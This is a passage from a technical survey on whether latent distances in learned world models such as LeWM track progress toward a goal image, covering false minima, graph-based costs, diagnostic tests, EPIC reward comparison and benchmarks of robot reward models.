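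Training the adapter requires successful attempts, but planning with the ordinary distance produces these only near the goal. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore began with starting positions close to each goal, trained the adapter on those attempts, and used it to plan from further away. In DotWall, they used eight successively wider starting areas and collected 6,121 attempts, of which 5,721 succeeded. They removed loops from the routes and also trained on failed attempts, ranking the observations in them by how close they were to successful routes in latent space.

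On goals absent from the adapter's training, overall success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 trials in DotWall and from 41 to 48 of 50 in PointMaze, where a ball moves through a U-shaped corridor. In PointMaze, planning with either distance solved all 25 trials that required no detour, so the whole gain came from trials that required one.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then moved the DotWall wall and doorway to four new arrangements without retraining the adapter. For four goals in each, they rendered an image with the ball at each of 688 positions and compared the latent distances with the length of the shortest route:

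| Measure | Ordinary distance | With adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of positions in the right order | 71.9% | 85.8% |
| Pairs in the right order, both across the wall from the goal | 48.5% | 77.1% |
| Mean Spearman rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Steps near the doorway that shorten the route but raise the distance | 39.2% | 15.6% |

The ordinary distance was no better than guessing for positions across the wall from the goal. The adapter never received route lengths in training, so its improvement suggests that it learned something about walls and doorways that applies beyond one layout. But the new layouts moved the wall by only 6 units and the doorway by 8, and the scenes otherwise looked the same. The test also used rendered images instead of predictions, and nobody ran the planner in the new layouts, so it shows that the distance transferred but not that the agent would reach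 its goals.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos also mapped the ordinary distance for DINOv2 and found that, as with I-JEPA, it didn't consistently rank positions by the length of the route. This is hard to reconcile with the 96% success that Zhou and colleagues reported in Wall, where DINO-WM also had to go through a door using an ordinary latent distance. The two studies used different encoders, world models and simulations, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered.

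Unlike a plain distance, an adapter needs a signal that an attempt has succeeded and a way to start attempts at chosen distances from the goal. A simulator easily provides both. But the number of starting positions grows quickly with the task's complexity. With ten positions per coordinate, a ball on a plane has 100 possible starting positions, while a gripper and a block with three coordinates each have a million combinations.

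## LeWorldModel: a latent distance measured across its whole range

A frozen encoder fixes the latents before anyone knows which differences a planner will need. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) instead trained the encoder and predictor together, using only recorded images and actions. Their model, LeWM, has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. One of its test environments is so simple that other researchers could measure the latent distance to the goal from everywhere in it.

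### Training both parts without collapse

LeWM is a JEPA, and its encoder turns each image into one vector of 192 numbers. Training minimises

‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

where Z holds the latents of a training batch and λ is 0.1. The first term is the prediction error. SIGReg prevents collapse by pushing the latents towards a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and, for each direction, computes

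∫ w(t) · | (1/N) Σₙ e^(i·t·hₙ) − e^(−t²/2) |² dt

Here h₁ to h_N are the projected values, *i* is the square root of −1 and w(t) is a weighting. The average of e^(i·t·hₙ) describes how the values are distributed, and for a standard Gaussian it would be e^(−t²/2).

At t = 1, the Gaussian value is 0.61. If every latent were zero, the average would be 1 and the squared gap 0.155. If half the projected values were −1 and half were 1, the average would be 0.54 and the squared gap 0.004. Collapsed latents therefore get a much larger penalty than spread-out ones.

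Neither term depends on how many steps separate two states. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves that accurate prediction alone doesn't determine which of two goals is nearer. For example, if goal A is offset from the current latent by (2, 0) and goal B by (0, 1), B is nearer. Multiplying the second coordinate of every latent by 4 moves B to a distance of 4, so A becomes nearer. The predictions remain as accurate as before if the predictor undoes this scaling before each prediction and reapplies it afterwards. SIGReg discourages this stretching because it favours an equal spread in all directions, but it doesn't stop the latents from bending, which also changes the distances between them.

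LeWM plans with the cross-entropy method, and its terminal cost is the squared Euclidean distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖². Each candidate plan covers 25 steps, and the agent carries out all 25 before planning again. Planning takes less than a second and is up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, mainly because LeWM encodes each image as one vector instead of a grid of patch vectors.

### A dot, two rooms and a doorway

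TwoRoom is the simplest of the four environments in which Maes and colleagues tested LeWM. A dot, seen from directly above, has to go through a single doorway to reach a target in the other room. The training recordings come from a simple, noisy controller that heads for the doorway and then for the target.

LeWM reached 87% of goals 25 steps away, fewer than both DINO-WM and PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also trains its encoder and predictor together. Missing information doesn't explain the gap. Maes and colleagues fitted a linear formula to read the dot's position from each model's latent. Its output had a correlation of 0.996 with the true position for both LeWM and PLDM, but only 0.824 for DINO-WM, even though DINO-WM planned better than LeWM.

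Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg causes the planning failures. The image depends only on the dot's two coordinates, so the latents of all possible images form a two-dimensional surface inside a 192-dimensional space. A flat surface would vary in only two directions, which SIGReg would penalise. The penalty therefore favours a surface that bends through many directions, but nobody has directly tested whether this bending causes the failures.

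The same simplicity makes latent distances in TwoRoom easy to check. A researcher can put the dot anywhere, render and encode the image, and compare the latent distance with the true one.

### Flat beyond the first few steps

Joyjeet Singh did this in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, using models from his own earlier reproduction of LeWM, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026). With the main model, the planner reached 94% of goals at an offset of 25 recorded steps but only 26% at an offset of 100. He then compared latent and true distances for 7,140 pairs of positions:

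| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
| --- | --- |
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Most of the rise in latent distance happens within the first 20 units. The latent distance levels off near 80 and declines slightly beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal can lower the planner's cost.

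The plateau is close to the distance that SIGReg alone would produce. Two latents drawn independently from a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions are about √(2 × 192) ≈ 19.6 apart. So when two positions are more than about 60 units apart, their latents are about as far apart as two independent draws.

The failures fit these measurements. At an offset of 100, the planner reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failures, the dot finished farther from its goal than it had started. The decline in the table is under 4%, so it probably matters less than the flat stretch before it, which gives the search almost no guidance.

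Poor predictions could also have caused the failures, so Joyjeet Singh ran the predictor forward under recorded actions. The planner uses predictions at most 25 steps ahead. At 25 steps, the predictor's error was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and at 75 steps it was still only 19%.

### Three costs on the same latents

A linear formula fitted to 350 of the dot's positions recovered 150 others with an R² of 0.99 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of 1.7 units. The planner could therefore use the distance between decoded positions as its cost, with no change to the encoder or predictor.

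Joyjeet Singh also trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two frames of the same recording. This temporal cost needs no position labels. He checked how the costs treat the wall by comparing pairs of positions at the same straight-line distance, some in the same room and some in different rooms:

| Cost | Cost across the wall, relative to the same room | Success at offset 25 | Success at offset 100 |
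| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared latent distance | 0.96 | 94% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 92% | 88% |
| Learned temporal cost | 1.24 | 98% | 98% |

Squared latent distance makes the far side of the wall look slightly nearer than it is. The cost based on decoded positions doesn't account for the wall, while the temporal cost adds 24% for crossing it. These ratios are the evidence for the paper's explanation, given in the first section, that success depends on reachability. But each success rate comes from 50 trials, and the temporal cost succeeded in only five more trials than decoded position. Chance could explain that difference, but the gains over latent distance are far too large to be due to chance.

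The result changed when he used the weights that Maes and colleagues had released. At offset 100, the planner reached 14% of goals with latent distance, 70% with decoded position and 34% with the temporal cost. He attributes the reversal to the less accurate predictor in the released model. The first version of the temporal network had learned only from encoded images, but the planner applies it to predicted latents, where its average error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 steps. A linear formula should lose less accuracy when its inputs differ from the training data.

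This account is incomplete, because the 34% comes from a second version that also trained on predicted latents. Its average error on them was only 8.2 steps, compared with 12.9 for the network that reached 98% on the other model. However, both measurements used recorded actions, and a planner searches among unrecorded ones. The planner may have found predicted latents that the second network scored too favourably.

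He also compared four trained models using plain latent distance. Two models whose latent distances ranked positions fairly well (Spearman correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) reached 80% and 66% of the distant goals. The other two, at 0.45 and 0.42, reached 26% and 14%. This supports measuring the distance before planning with it, but it doesn't identify what makes a distance good, because the models differed in how many past frames the predictor used, how they represented actions and how they scaled the pixels.

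All these results come from one environment and one training run per model, so they may not generalize. In his earlier reproduction, a finding about LeWM's mechanism, which he had specified in advance, did not hold when he switched to another model.

### False minima on a map

Averages over thousands of pairs don't show how latent distance changes on the way to a single goal. You et al. trained their own LeWM and drew a cost map for each TwoRoom goal, showing the latent distance to the goal from each of 1,882 dot positions. As the first section reported, latent distance ranked positions well only near the goal. It also dipped in some places far from the goal, and the dot got stuck there.

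The maps show where these dips are. In one failure the dot stopped in a far corner of its starting room, in another against the far wall, and in a third beside the doorway. All three places were 83 to 109 pixels from the goal by the shortest route. Two were among the 5% of positions on their maps with the smallest latent distance to the goal, and the other was among the lowest 30%. They are false minima, although no wall blocked the dot's way back towards the doorway.

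You et al. then made two-dimensional maps of the latents. Methods that rely on each latent's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, and distances on their maps had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 with the true straight-line distances. Methods that use Euclidean distances between all latents folded the rooms over each other, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.52. Nearby latents therefore belong to nearby positions, and the errors arise over longer distances.

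They conclude that the latents lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and that the planner should measure distance along it. A strip of paper bent almost into a circle shows the difference. Let the circle have radius 1 and put the goal at one end of the strip:

| Distance from the goal along the strip | Straight-line distance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.68 |
| 3.14 | 2.00 |
| 4.5 | 1.56 |
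| 5.5 (the other end) | 0.76 |

The far end of the strip is closer to the goal in a straight line than a point only 1 away along the strip. It is a false minimum because an agent starting there has to pass through points at straight-line distances of up to 2 from the goal to reach it.

### The neighbourhood-graph cost

You and colleagues estimate distance along the surface with a graph:

1. Encode 5,000 training images, each from a different recording. Their latents v₁, v₂, … are the nodes.
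2. Link two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest. The length of the link is the Euclidean distance between them.
3. If the graph is in separate pieces, connect them with the shortest possible links.
4. Compute D_ij, the length of the shortest path between every pair of nodes.

During planning, let *q* be a predicted final latent and *g* the goal latent. The cost has two cases:

C(q, g) = ‖q − g‖, if ‖q − g‖ ≤ min(ρ_q, ρ_g)

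C(q, g) = min_{i,j} [ ‖q − v_i‖ + D_ij + ‖v_j − g‖ ], otherwise

Here ρ_q and ρ_g are the distances from *q* and *g* to their 15th-nearest nodes, so the Euclidean distance applies only when *q* and *g* are close neighbours. In the second case, *i* ranges over the four nodes nearest to *q* and *j* over the four nearest to *g*.

If the paper strip has a node every 0.5 and links join nodes at most 0.5 apart in a straight line, the path from the far end to the goal has 11 links of 0.495 each, for a total of 5.44, and the false minimum is gone. If links could be up to 0.8 long, one would join the two ends directly and the false minimum would return.

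The same thing can happen in TwoRoom. When You and colleagues used 625 nodes, or linked each node to as many as 60 neighbours, some links crossed the wall, and success at an offset of 75 steps fell from 96% to 57% and 45% respectively. Even with the standard settings, one of the nine graphs they built for three training runs had two links through the wall. With that graph, the planner succeeded on 16% of the goals whose shortest path used those links and on 96% of the others. Plotting the nodes as positions shows such links in TwoRoom, but they would be much harder to spot in a task involving a robot arm with several joints and objects.

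### Results on four tasks

The graph cost could help for a reason that has nothing to do with paths. It penalises predicted latents that are far from every training latent, and such latents may be prediction errors that happen to land near the goal. You and colleagues tested this with a control that keeps the same nodes and the same penalty but replaces D_ij with the Euclidean distance between the nodes. These are the success rates over 300 pairs of starts and goals per row, with three planner seeds each:

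| Task | Goal offset | Latent distance | Control | Graph cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwoRoom | 25 | 91.4% | 86.6% | 99.8% |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 25 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Reacher | 100 | 80.6% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Cube | 25 | 47.6% | 44.1% | 57.9% |
| Cube | 100 | 34.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Push-T | 25 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| Push-T | 100 | 12.8% | 9.8% | 27.9% |

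The control helped noticeably only in TwoRoom with distant goals, where it produced much less than the full gain. The benefit therefore comes mostly from measuring along the graph. A longer search did not provide the same benefit. With latent distance, searching four times as many candidate plans raised success by at most 3.2 points. Measuring along the graph made each search at most 7% slower.

This evidence is broader than the single-environment study by Joyjeet Singh. Two more training runs and the weights released by Maes and colleagues gave similar gains. However, all the starts and goals came from recordings used to train the world model. The graph was built without those recordings, but nobody has tested goals unlike any of its nodes.

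### Planning with perfect predictions

You and colleagues also replaced the predictor with the simulator, which carried out every candidate plan and rendered the actual final image. Any failure that remained had to come from the encoder, the cost or the search. This is slow, so they used 100 pairs and one planner seed:

| Task and offset | Latent distance, learned predictor | Latent distance, perfect predictions | Graph cost, learned predictor | Graph cost, perfect predictions |
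| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| Push-T, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

Perfect predictions barely improved planning with latent distance at the longest offsets, and in TwoRoom they lowered its success at every offset. At offset 25, the planner failed on 16 pairs with perfect predictions but solved 11 of them with the learned predictor. With perfect predictions, the dot stopped beside the doorway in all 11, because moving towards the goal from there at first raised the true latent distance. You and colleagues suggest that prediction errors sometimes made a plan through the doorway look better than it was, which got the dot out of this local minimum by luck.

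### Badly shaped or badly read

These failures may occur because the latent space has the wrong shape, in which case the encoder needs retraining until plain distance works. Or the planner may be using an acceptable space badly, and then only the cost function needs to change.

In TwoRoom, the evidence favours changing the cost, because the same latents gave 26% success with one cost and 98% with another. But the shape of the latent space also matters, since two of the models in Joyjeet Singh's comparison planned fairly well with the plain distance. Retraining an encoder until its distances match straight-line distances in the room would not account for the wall, and the decoded-position cost has the same limitation.

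According to *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models* (2026), a latent distance can be wrong in places as long as it doesn't rank states backwards along the predicted steps on which the planner acts. It can fail even this condition when every route to the goal includes a sharp turn, because the way to the turn may lead away from the goal.

Other researchers have retrained encoders to straighten the paths that latents follow over time, to match distances between true states, or to reveal which states the agent can reach. Some instead plan towards learned intermediate goals.

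A learned cost on fixed latents does not always improve on latent distance. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* compares latent distance with a learned value function, both using LeWM and the cross-entropy method. At 100 steps, the value function raised success from 13% to 73% in TwoRoom and from 58% to 78% in Cube. In Reacher, where latent distance already worked well, it lowered success from 80% to 63% under a strict tolerance. The graph cost avoids part of this risk by switching back to Euclidean distance near the goal.

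### Training on the quantities that define success

Latent distance can also be too coarse near the goal, where its ranking is best. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) tested LeWM on a cube-stacking task that counts as a success when the gripper is within 2 cm of its goal position and the cube is within 4 cm of its own. A linear formula for predicting the gripper's position from the latent had a median error of 3.2 cm, more than the 2 cm allowed, so latent distance may not separate a success from a near miss.

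They added a term to the training loss for each quantity *k* in the success criterion, such as the gripper's or the cube's position:

(λ_k / d_k) · [ mean_t ‖W_k z_t − p_t‖² + mean_t ‖W_k ẑ_t − p_t‖² ]

Here p_t is the recorded value of the quantity, d_k is its dimension, λ_k is a weight and W_k is a linear map learned during training. The same W_k has to work on both encoded and predicted latents, because the planner compares them. After training, Hara and Suzuki discard W_k and plan with the ordinary latent distance. Training on the gripper's position reduced the gripper error to 0.14 cm.

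In stacking, LeWM succeeded in 30.1% of 2,000 trials without the extra loss. The changes in percentage points were:

| Quantities in the extra loss | All trials | Trials where only the gripper had to move | Trials where the cube had to move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cube | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

Training on one quantity improved results in the trials that depended on it and worsened them in the others. The model trained on the cube's position encoded the gripper more accurately than the original model did, but was worse at placing it. This may be because the latent distance came to depend more on the cube and less on the gripper, though Hara and Suzuki did not test this explanation.

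With every quantity in the criterion included, success rose by 3.4 points in Cube and 3.5 in Push-T. It fell by 0.6 points, within the margin of error, in a task where the robot inserts a coffee pod. The gains are small and come from single training runs, and five stacking models trained on both quantities, with different weights and seeds, gained between 1.4 and 11.4 points. The method also needs recorded object positions, which a simulator provides but a robot with only a camera lacks. All the goals were 25 steps away, and Hara and Suzuki leave out tasks with walls, so their loss doesn't address the plateau and false minima in TwoRoom.

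### Why contact stays hard

Better costs nearly solve TwoRoom and Reacher but not Cube or Push-T, where the agent has to move an object by touching it. The graph cost's rank correlation with a measure of the remaining movement was about 0.94 in TwoRoom, 0.99 in Reacher, 0.75 in Cube and 0.55 in Push-T. (In Cube and Push-T this measure is only approximate, because it ignores grasping and the detour needed to get behind a block.)

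You et al. attribute the difficulty to states that look alike but respond differently to the same action. Moving the gripper up lifts the cube if the gripper is holding it, but leaves the cube on the table if the gripper is a few millimetres away. The two images are nearly identical, so their latents may be close together, and a short link between them in the graph would then fail to reflect the actions needed to grasp the cube.

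Contact also makes some changes hard to undo. An agent that can only push may get a block into a corner in a few steps but need many more to get it out, or be unable to. Euclidean distance and path length through this graph are the same in both directions. A learned distance that depends on direction could represent the difference if its training data included attempts both ways.

The predictor makes errors at contact too. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, LeWM sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to a gripper that had missed it. The final latent then looks like success, so the planner would choose that plan even with a perfect cost function. Retraining the world model on the trained planner's attempts, and then retraining the planner, made these errors less common. Success in Cube at 25 steps rose from 92.7% to 95.0%, but doing nothing scores 56% on that test because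 the cube often starts close enough to its goal.

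## How to test whether a latent distance tracks progress

A latent distance can mislead an agent because the encoder left out an object, because the object contributes too little to the distance, or because the direct route to the goal is blocked. Planning can also fail because the predictor or the search is poor. No single test separates all these causes, so it makes sense to start with tests that need only images and an encoder before those that need a planner or a trained policy. Every test should use the agent's own encoder, image size and distance formula. It should also use several goal images, since a distance can work for one goal and fail for another.

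### Compare it with the true state

In a simulator, you can put the scene in many states, render and encode each one, and measure its latent distance to the goal image. You can then compute the rank correlation between these distances and the true ones, such as the puck's distance to its target. If the scene has several parts, you can test each by moving it while the others stay still. If the correlation is near zero when only the puck moves, the latent distance hardly tracks how far the puck is from its target.

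The correlation should also be computed separately for near and far states. In TwoRoom, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found a correlation of 0.67 for positions up to 20 units apart, but at most 0.18 in any farther distance band.

This test detects missing or underweighted objects but not walls or detours, because the difference between two sets of coordinates doesn't depend on what lies between them.

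### Compare it with the shortest route

The test can account for walls by using the number of steps on the shortest possible route instead of the true distance. In a maze, a computer can count these steps exactly. In a task with objects, the number of steps a good policy needs is a rough substitute.

Even a high correlation with route length doesn't rule out a trap. Suppose a corridor runs from a start S through C, B and A to the goal G, and a dead end X opens off S:

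| State | Neighbours | Steps to the goal | Latent distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | G, B | 1 | 1 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 2 |
| C | B, S | 3 | 3 |
| S | C, X | 4 | 4 |
| X | S | 5 | 2.5 |

The two measures agree on the ranks of G, A and B. They differ by one place for C, one for S and two for X, so Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 × (1² + 1² + 2²) / (6 × 35) = 0.83

and 13 of the 15 pairs of states are in the right order. But consider a greedy agent, which moves to the neighbour with the lowest latent distance if that is lower than its own. From S it goes to X, because 2.5 is less than 3. The only way out of X leads back to S, at 4, so the agent stays there, as far from the goal as it can be.

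A low correlation can also be harmless. Suppose two corridors meet at the goal. One has states 1 and 2 steps away, with latent distances of 4 and 5, and the other has states 1, 2 and 3 steps away, with latent distances of 1, 2 and 3. The rank correlation, counting the goal itself at distance 0, is only 0.56, but a greedy agent reaches the goal from every state because the latent distance falls with each step toward the goal in both corridors.

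The share of starting states from which a greedy agent reaches the goal is therefore worth reporting. In the first example it is three out of five, which can't be inferred from the correlation of 0.83.

### How much distortion an agent can tolerate

Let *d* be the number of steps to the goal and *D* the latent distance. The distortion is bounded if there are two positive constants κ₁ and κ₂ such that, for every state,

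κ₁d ≤ D ≤ κ₂d

The ratio of the constants limits how badly the distance can misrank two states. Suppose the agent prefers state P to state Q because D(P) ≤ D(Q). Then

κ₁d(P) ≤ D(P) ≤ D(Q) ≤ κ₂d(Q), so d(P) ≤ (κ₂/κ₁) · d(Q)

The preferred state can be up to κ₂/κ₁ times as far from the goal as the alternative. If κ₁ is 0.5 and κ₂ is 2, a state 20 steps away and a state 5 steps away can both have a latent distance of 10. A slight error can then make the agent choose the state that is four times as far away.

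The same constants show how far ahead a planner has to look. After *m* steps along the shortest route, the latent distance is at most κ₂(d − m), while staying put leaves it at κ₁d or more. Following the route is therefore sure to look better than staying put if

m > (1 − κ₁/κ₂) · d

In the six-state example, κ₁ is 0.5 (at X) and κ₂ is 1. From X, with *d* = 5, the planner has to look more than 2.5 steps ahead. Three steps are enough because they lead to B, whose latent distance of 2 is lower than X's 2.5. If κ₂/κ₁ were 4, the planner would have to look across three quarters of the remaining route.

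A plateau in *D* makes the ratio large. If *D* stays near 20 while *d* grows from 20 to 200, the ratio is at least 10. The condition fails if a finished scene has a positive latent distance, for instance because the light has changed. In that case *d* is 0, so no κ₂ is large enough.

### Check the order of frames in successful recordings

Outside a simulator, there are no route lengths to compare with a latent distance, but a recording of a successful attempt shows the order in which the views occurred. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used this order to define a score called value-order correlation (VOC). It is the rank correlation between a model's progress estimates for the frames of an expert recording and the frames' order in time. For a latent distance D, the progress estimate is −D, and a VOC of 1 means that the distance fell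 at every step.

In the six-state example, a recording from S to G has latent distances of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its VOC is a perfect 1, even though the trap X is right next to the start, because the recording never visits X. Collecting more successes doesn't solve this, because attempts that end in a dead end aren't successes. Recordings of successes can show that a distance is wrong along the usual route, but finding false minima elsewhere requires failures, random movement or rendered states.

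VOC can also be high for the wrong reason. Ma and colleagues asked a vision-language model to estimate how complete a task was in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising estimates even for failed attempts, so they shuffled all but the first frame. A latent distance has a related problem if the goal image is the last frame of the same recording because, as Ma and colleagues point out, simple visual similarity to that frame can produce the right order. A goal image from another recording makes the test harder.

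A low VOC can also come from the recordings or the task rather than from a bad measure. With the same model, average VOC was 0.74 on one collection of robot demonstrations and −0.01 on another, DROID, where many low-scoring recordings had poor camera angles or a blocked view. VOC suits tasks with one natural order, but in wiping or stirring, later frames can look just like earlier ones.

VOC was somewhat related to policy success. On seven tasks for a real two-armed robot, Ma and colleagues used the progress estimates to give more weight to actions that seemed to advance the task. This lowered success by about 2 trials in 10 in the two tasks with a VOC below 0.2. Of the five tasks with a VOC of 0.43 or more, four improved and one stayed the same. The rank correlation between VOC and the change in success is about 0.64, but this is weak evidence because there were only seven tasks with ten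 trials each.

### Probe the latent for missing information

When a distance fails these comparisons, a probe helps explain why. A probe is a small model trained to recover a true quantity, such as the puck's position, from the frozen latent. It should be tested on states outside its training data.

If a flexible probe fails, the latent probably doesn't contain the information in usable form, and the encoder or its training data has to change. If the probe succeeds but the distance doesn't track the puck, the latent contains the information, and a new cost function may be enough. A probe can't show that a distance is good, because it learns its own weights for the latent's numbers. In TwoRoom, for example, a probe recovered the dot's position almost perfectly from LeWM's latents, but the planner missed most of the distant goals.

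Comparing a latent space with that of a model that plans well is a poor substitute for these tests. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared several predictors with a DINO-WM predictor that solved every maze trial. Those built on larger DINOv2 encoders had the most similar internal geometry but solved only 72% to 74% of trials, while one built on SigLIP, a different kind of encoder, was less similar and solved every trial.

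### Change only something irrelevant

The next test compares two changes in latent distance: the change from altering the lighting, the background, the camera or an unrelated object while the task's state stays fixed, and the change from a little real progress near the goal.

Switching on a lamp can make a finished scene score worse than an unfinished one if it raises the distance by more than the last five steps of the task reduce it. A comparison with randomly chosen scenes, as in the denoising factor described earlier, could miss this because random scenes usually differ by much more than five steps.

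This test reveals sensitivity only to the features someone thinks to change. It should also include changes the robot can cause, such as blocking the camera with its arm, because the agent can exploit those.

### Optimise it hard and check the true outcome

The tests so far use states that the tester chose. A planner or a policy in training searches for states with low latent distance, so it can find false minima that the tester missed. The tester can check for this by increasing the number of candidate plans, the number of search rounds or the training time, and recording both the latent distance and the true outcome. If the distance keeps falling while the true outcome stops improving or gets worse, the agent is exploiting errors in the distance, as policies did with the fixed success classifiers in the VICE section.

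Poor results don't prove that the distance is wrong, because the search may be too weak. Good results can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three outcomes. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent reaches A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

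A test that compares two distances this way should use the same starts, goals and random seeds for both. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did so in DotWall, and their adapted cost solved every case that the plain distance had solved, plus others. Separate sets of trials couldn't have shown that the adapted cost lost none of those cases.

### Replace the predictor with the simulator

If a planner still fails, a tester can replace the predictor with the simulator, as You et al. did when they tested LeWM. If the planner then succeeds, prediction errors caused the failure. If it fails even with perfect predictions, the tester can also replace the latent distance with the true route length. If the planner succeeds with that change, the latent distance was the problem. If it still fails, the problem is in the search.

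Success may even fall, because prediction errors can help a planner by luck, as they sometimes did in TwoRoom. The test is slow, and it needs a simulator that can return to the same state thousands of times.

A physical robot can't do that, but its recordings allow a partial check, which runs the predictor on the recorded actions and scores both the predicted latents and the encoded real images. The temporal cost in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* would have passed this check with Joyjeet Singh's own LeWM, where its average error rose by only 3%, but not with the released LeWM. The check covers only recorded actions, while a planner also evaluates others.

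### EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

When the true reward is known, as in a simulator, it can be compared directly with a learned one. Gleave and colleagues do this with a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which is unaffected by differences that don't change which policy is best. One such difference is scale, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same. Another is shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from *s* to *s′*, where Φ is any function of the state. Over an episode these additions cancel out, except for a term for the first state and one for the last, and discounting shrinks the last term towards zero.

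EPIC first removes the shaping by computing

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, A and S′ are states and an action drawn at random. It then measures the ordinary correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution:

EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

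Everything depends on the coverage distribution. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a simulated maze. It equals the true reward except near one place on the far side of a wall, where it pays more than the real goal does. They compared it with a reward learned from preferences between attempts:

| Reward | EPIC distance, random movement | Expert movement | Mixture of both | True return of a policy trained on it |
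| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On expert data, Mirage looks as good as the true reward and about 2,000 times closer to it than the learned reward does, but a policy trained on Mirage performs terribly. Expert data misses the false goal because experts never go near it, and random data usually misses it because random movement rarely gets past the wall. The mixture exposes the false goal because expert movement gets around the wall and random movement then strays. A latent distance with a false minimum would cause the same problem, so the test data should include states reached by wandering off from partly successful attempts.

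The mathematics has the same dependence. Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by optimising reward B instead of reward A is at most

16K ‖R_A‖₂ · EPIC / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the overall size of the reward on the coverage data, and K is the largest ratio between how often either optimal policy takes a step and how often that step appears in the data. If either policy takes a step that never appears in the data, no finite K exists and the bound doesn't apply.

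Later work found other weaknesses in EPIC. Its conversion pairs states at random, including pairs that no single action could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward can be inaccurate for such steps because it never trained on them. *STARC* (2023) calls a distance "sound" if a small value guarantees a small loss relative to the range of returns the agent could get, and proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound.

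For goal images, EPIC has two further limits. It treats a reward given only at the goal as identical to a shaped version that guides the agent at every step, though the shaped one is usually much easier to learn from. It also doesn't suit a planner's terminal cost, because it ignores the potential function Φ, and adding Φ to a final state's score can change which plan the planner chooses.

### Benchmarks of reward and progress models

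Since 2025, several benchmarks have tested models that judge robot recordings. Most are vision-language models given a written task, but the test designs also work for distances to a goal image.

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on RRM-Bench-1K, which has 1,117 videos of learned policies controlling five types of real robot. All the failures arose naturally, which was not true of any of the 12 earlier benchmarks they examined. Annotators marked when the robot completed part of the task and when it undid part of it. The evaluators had to determine, at one-second intervals, whether the robot had made progress or regressed.

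The table gives VOC on successful attempts, agreement with the true ranking of final outcomes (Kendall's τ), the share of setbacks that each evaluator detected, and the share of its setback alarms that were right:

| Evaluator | VOC | Outcome ranking | Setbacks detected | Correct alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | none given |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
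| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

A score based only on elapsed time gets the best VOC. Nine in ten of the scored intervals were advances, so flagging setbacks at random would be right about 10% of the time, and three of these evaluators do only moderately better. When the robot in one video knocked over the bookshelf it was filling, undoing all its progress, only five of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted lowered their scores. The hardest setbacks to detect were objects placed in the wrong spot, because the movement looks like success unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction.

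An evaluator that misses setbacks can still be useful for sorting finished attempts, because sorting only requires the final scores to be in roughly the right order. The tenth of attempts that RoboReward ranked highest contained about twice the usual share of complete successes.

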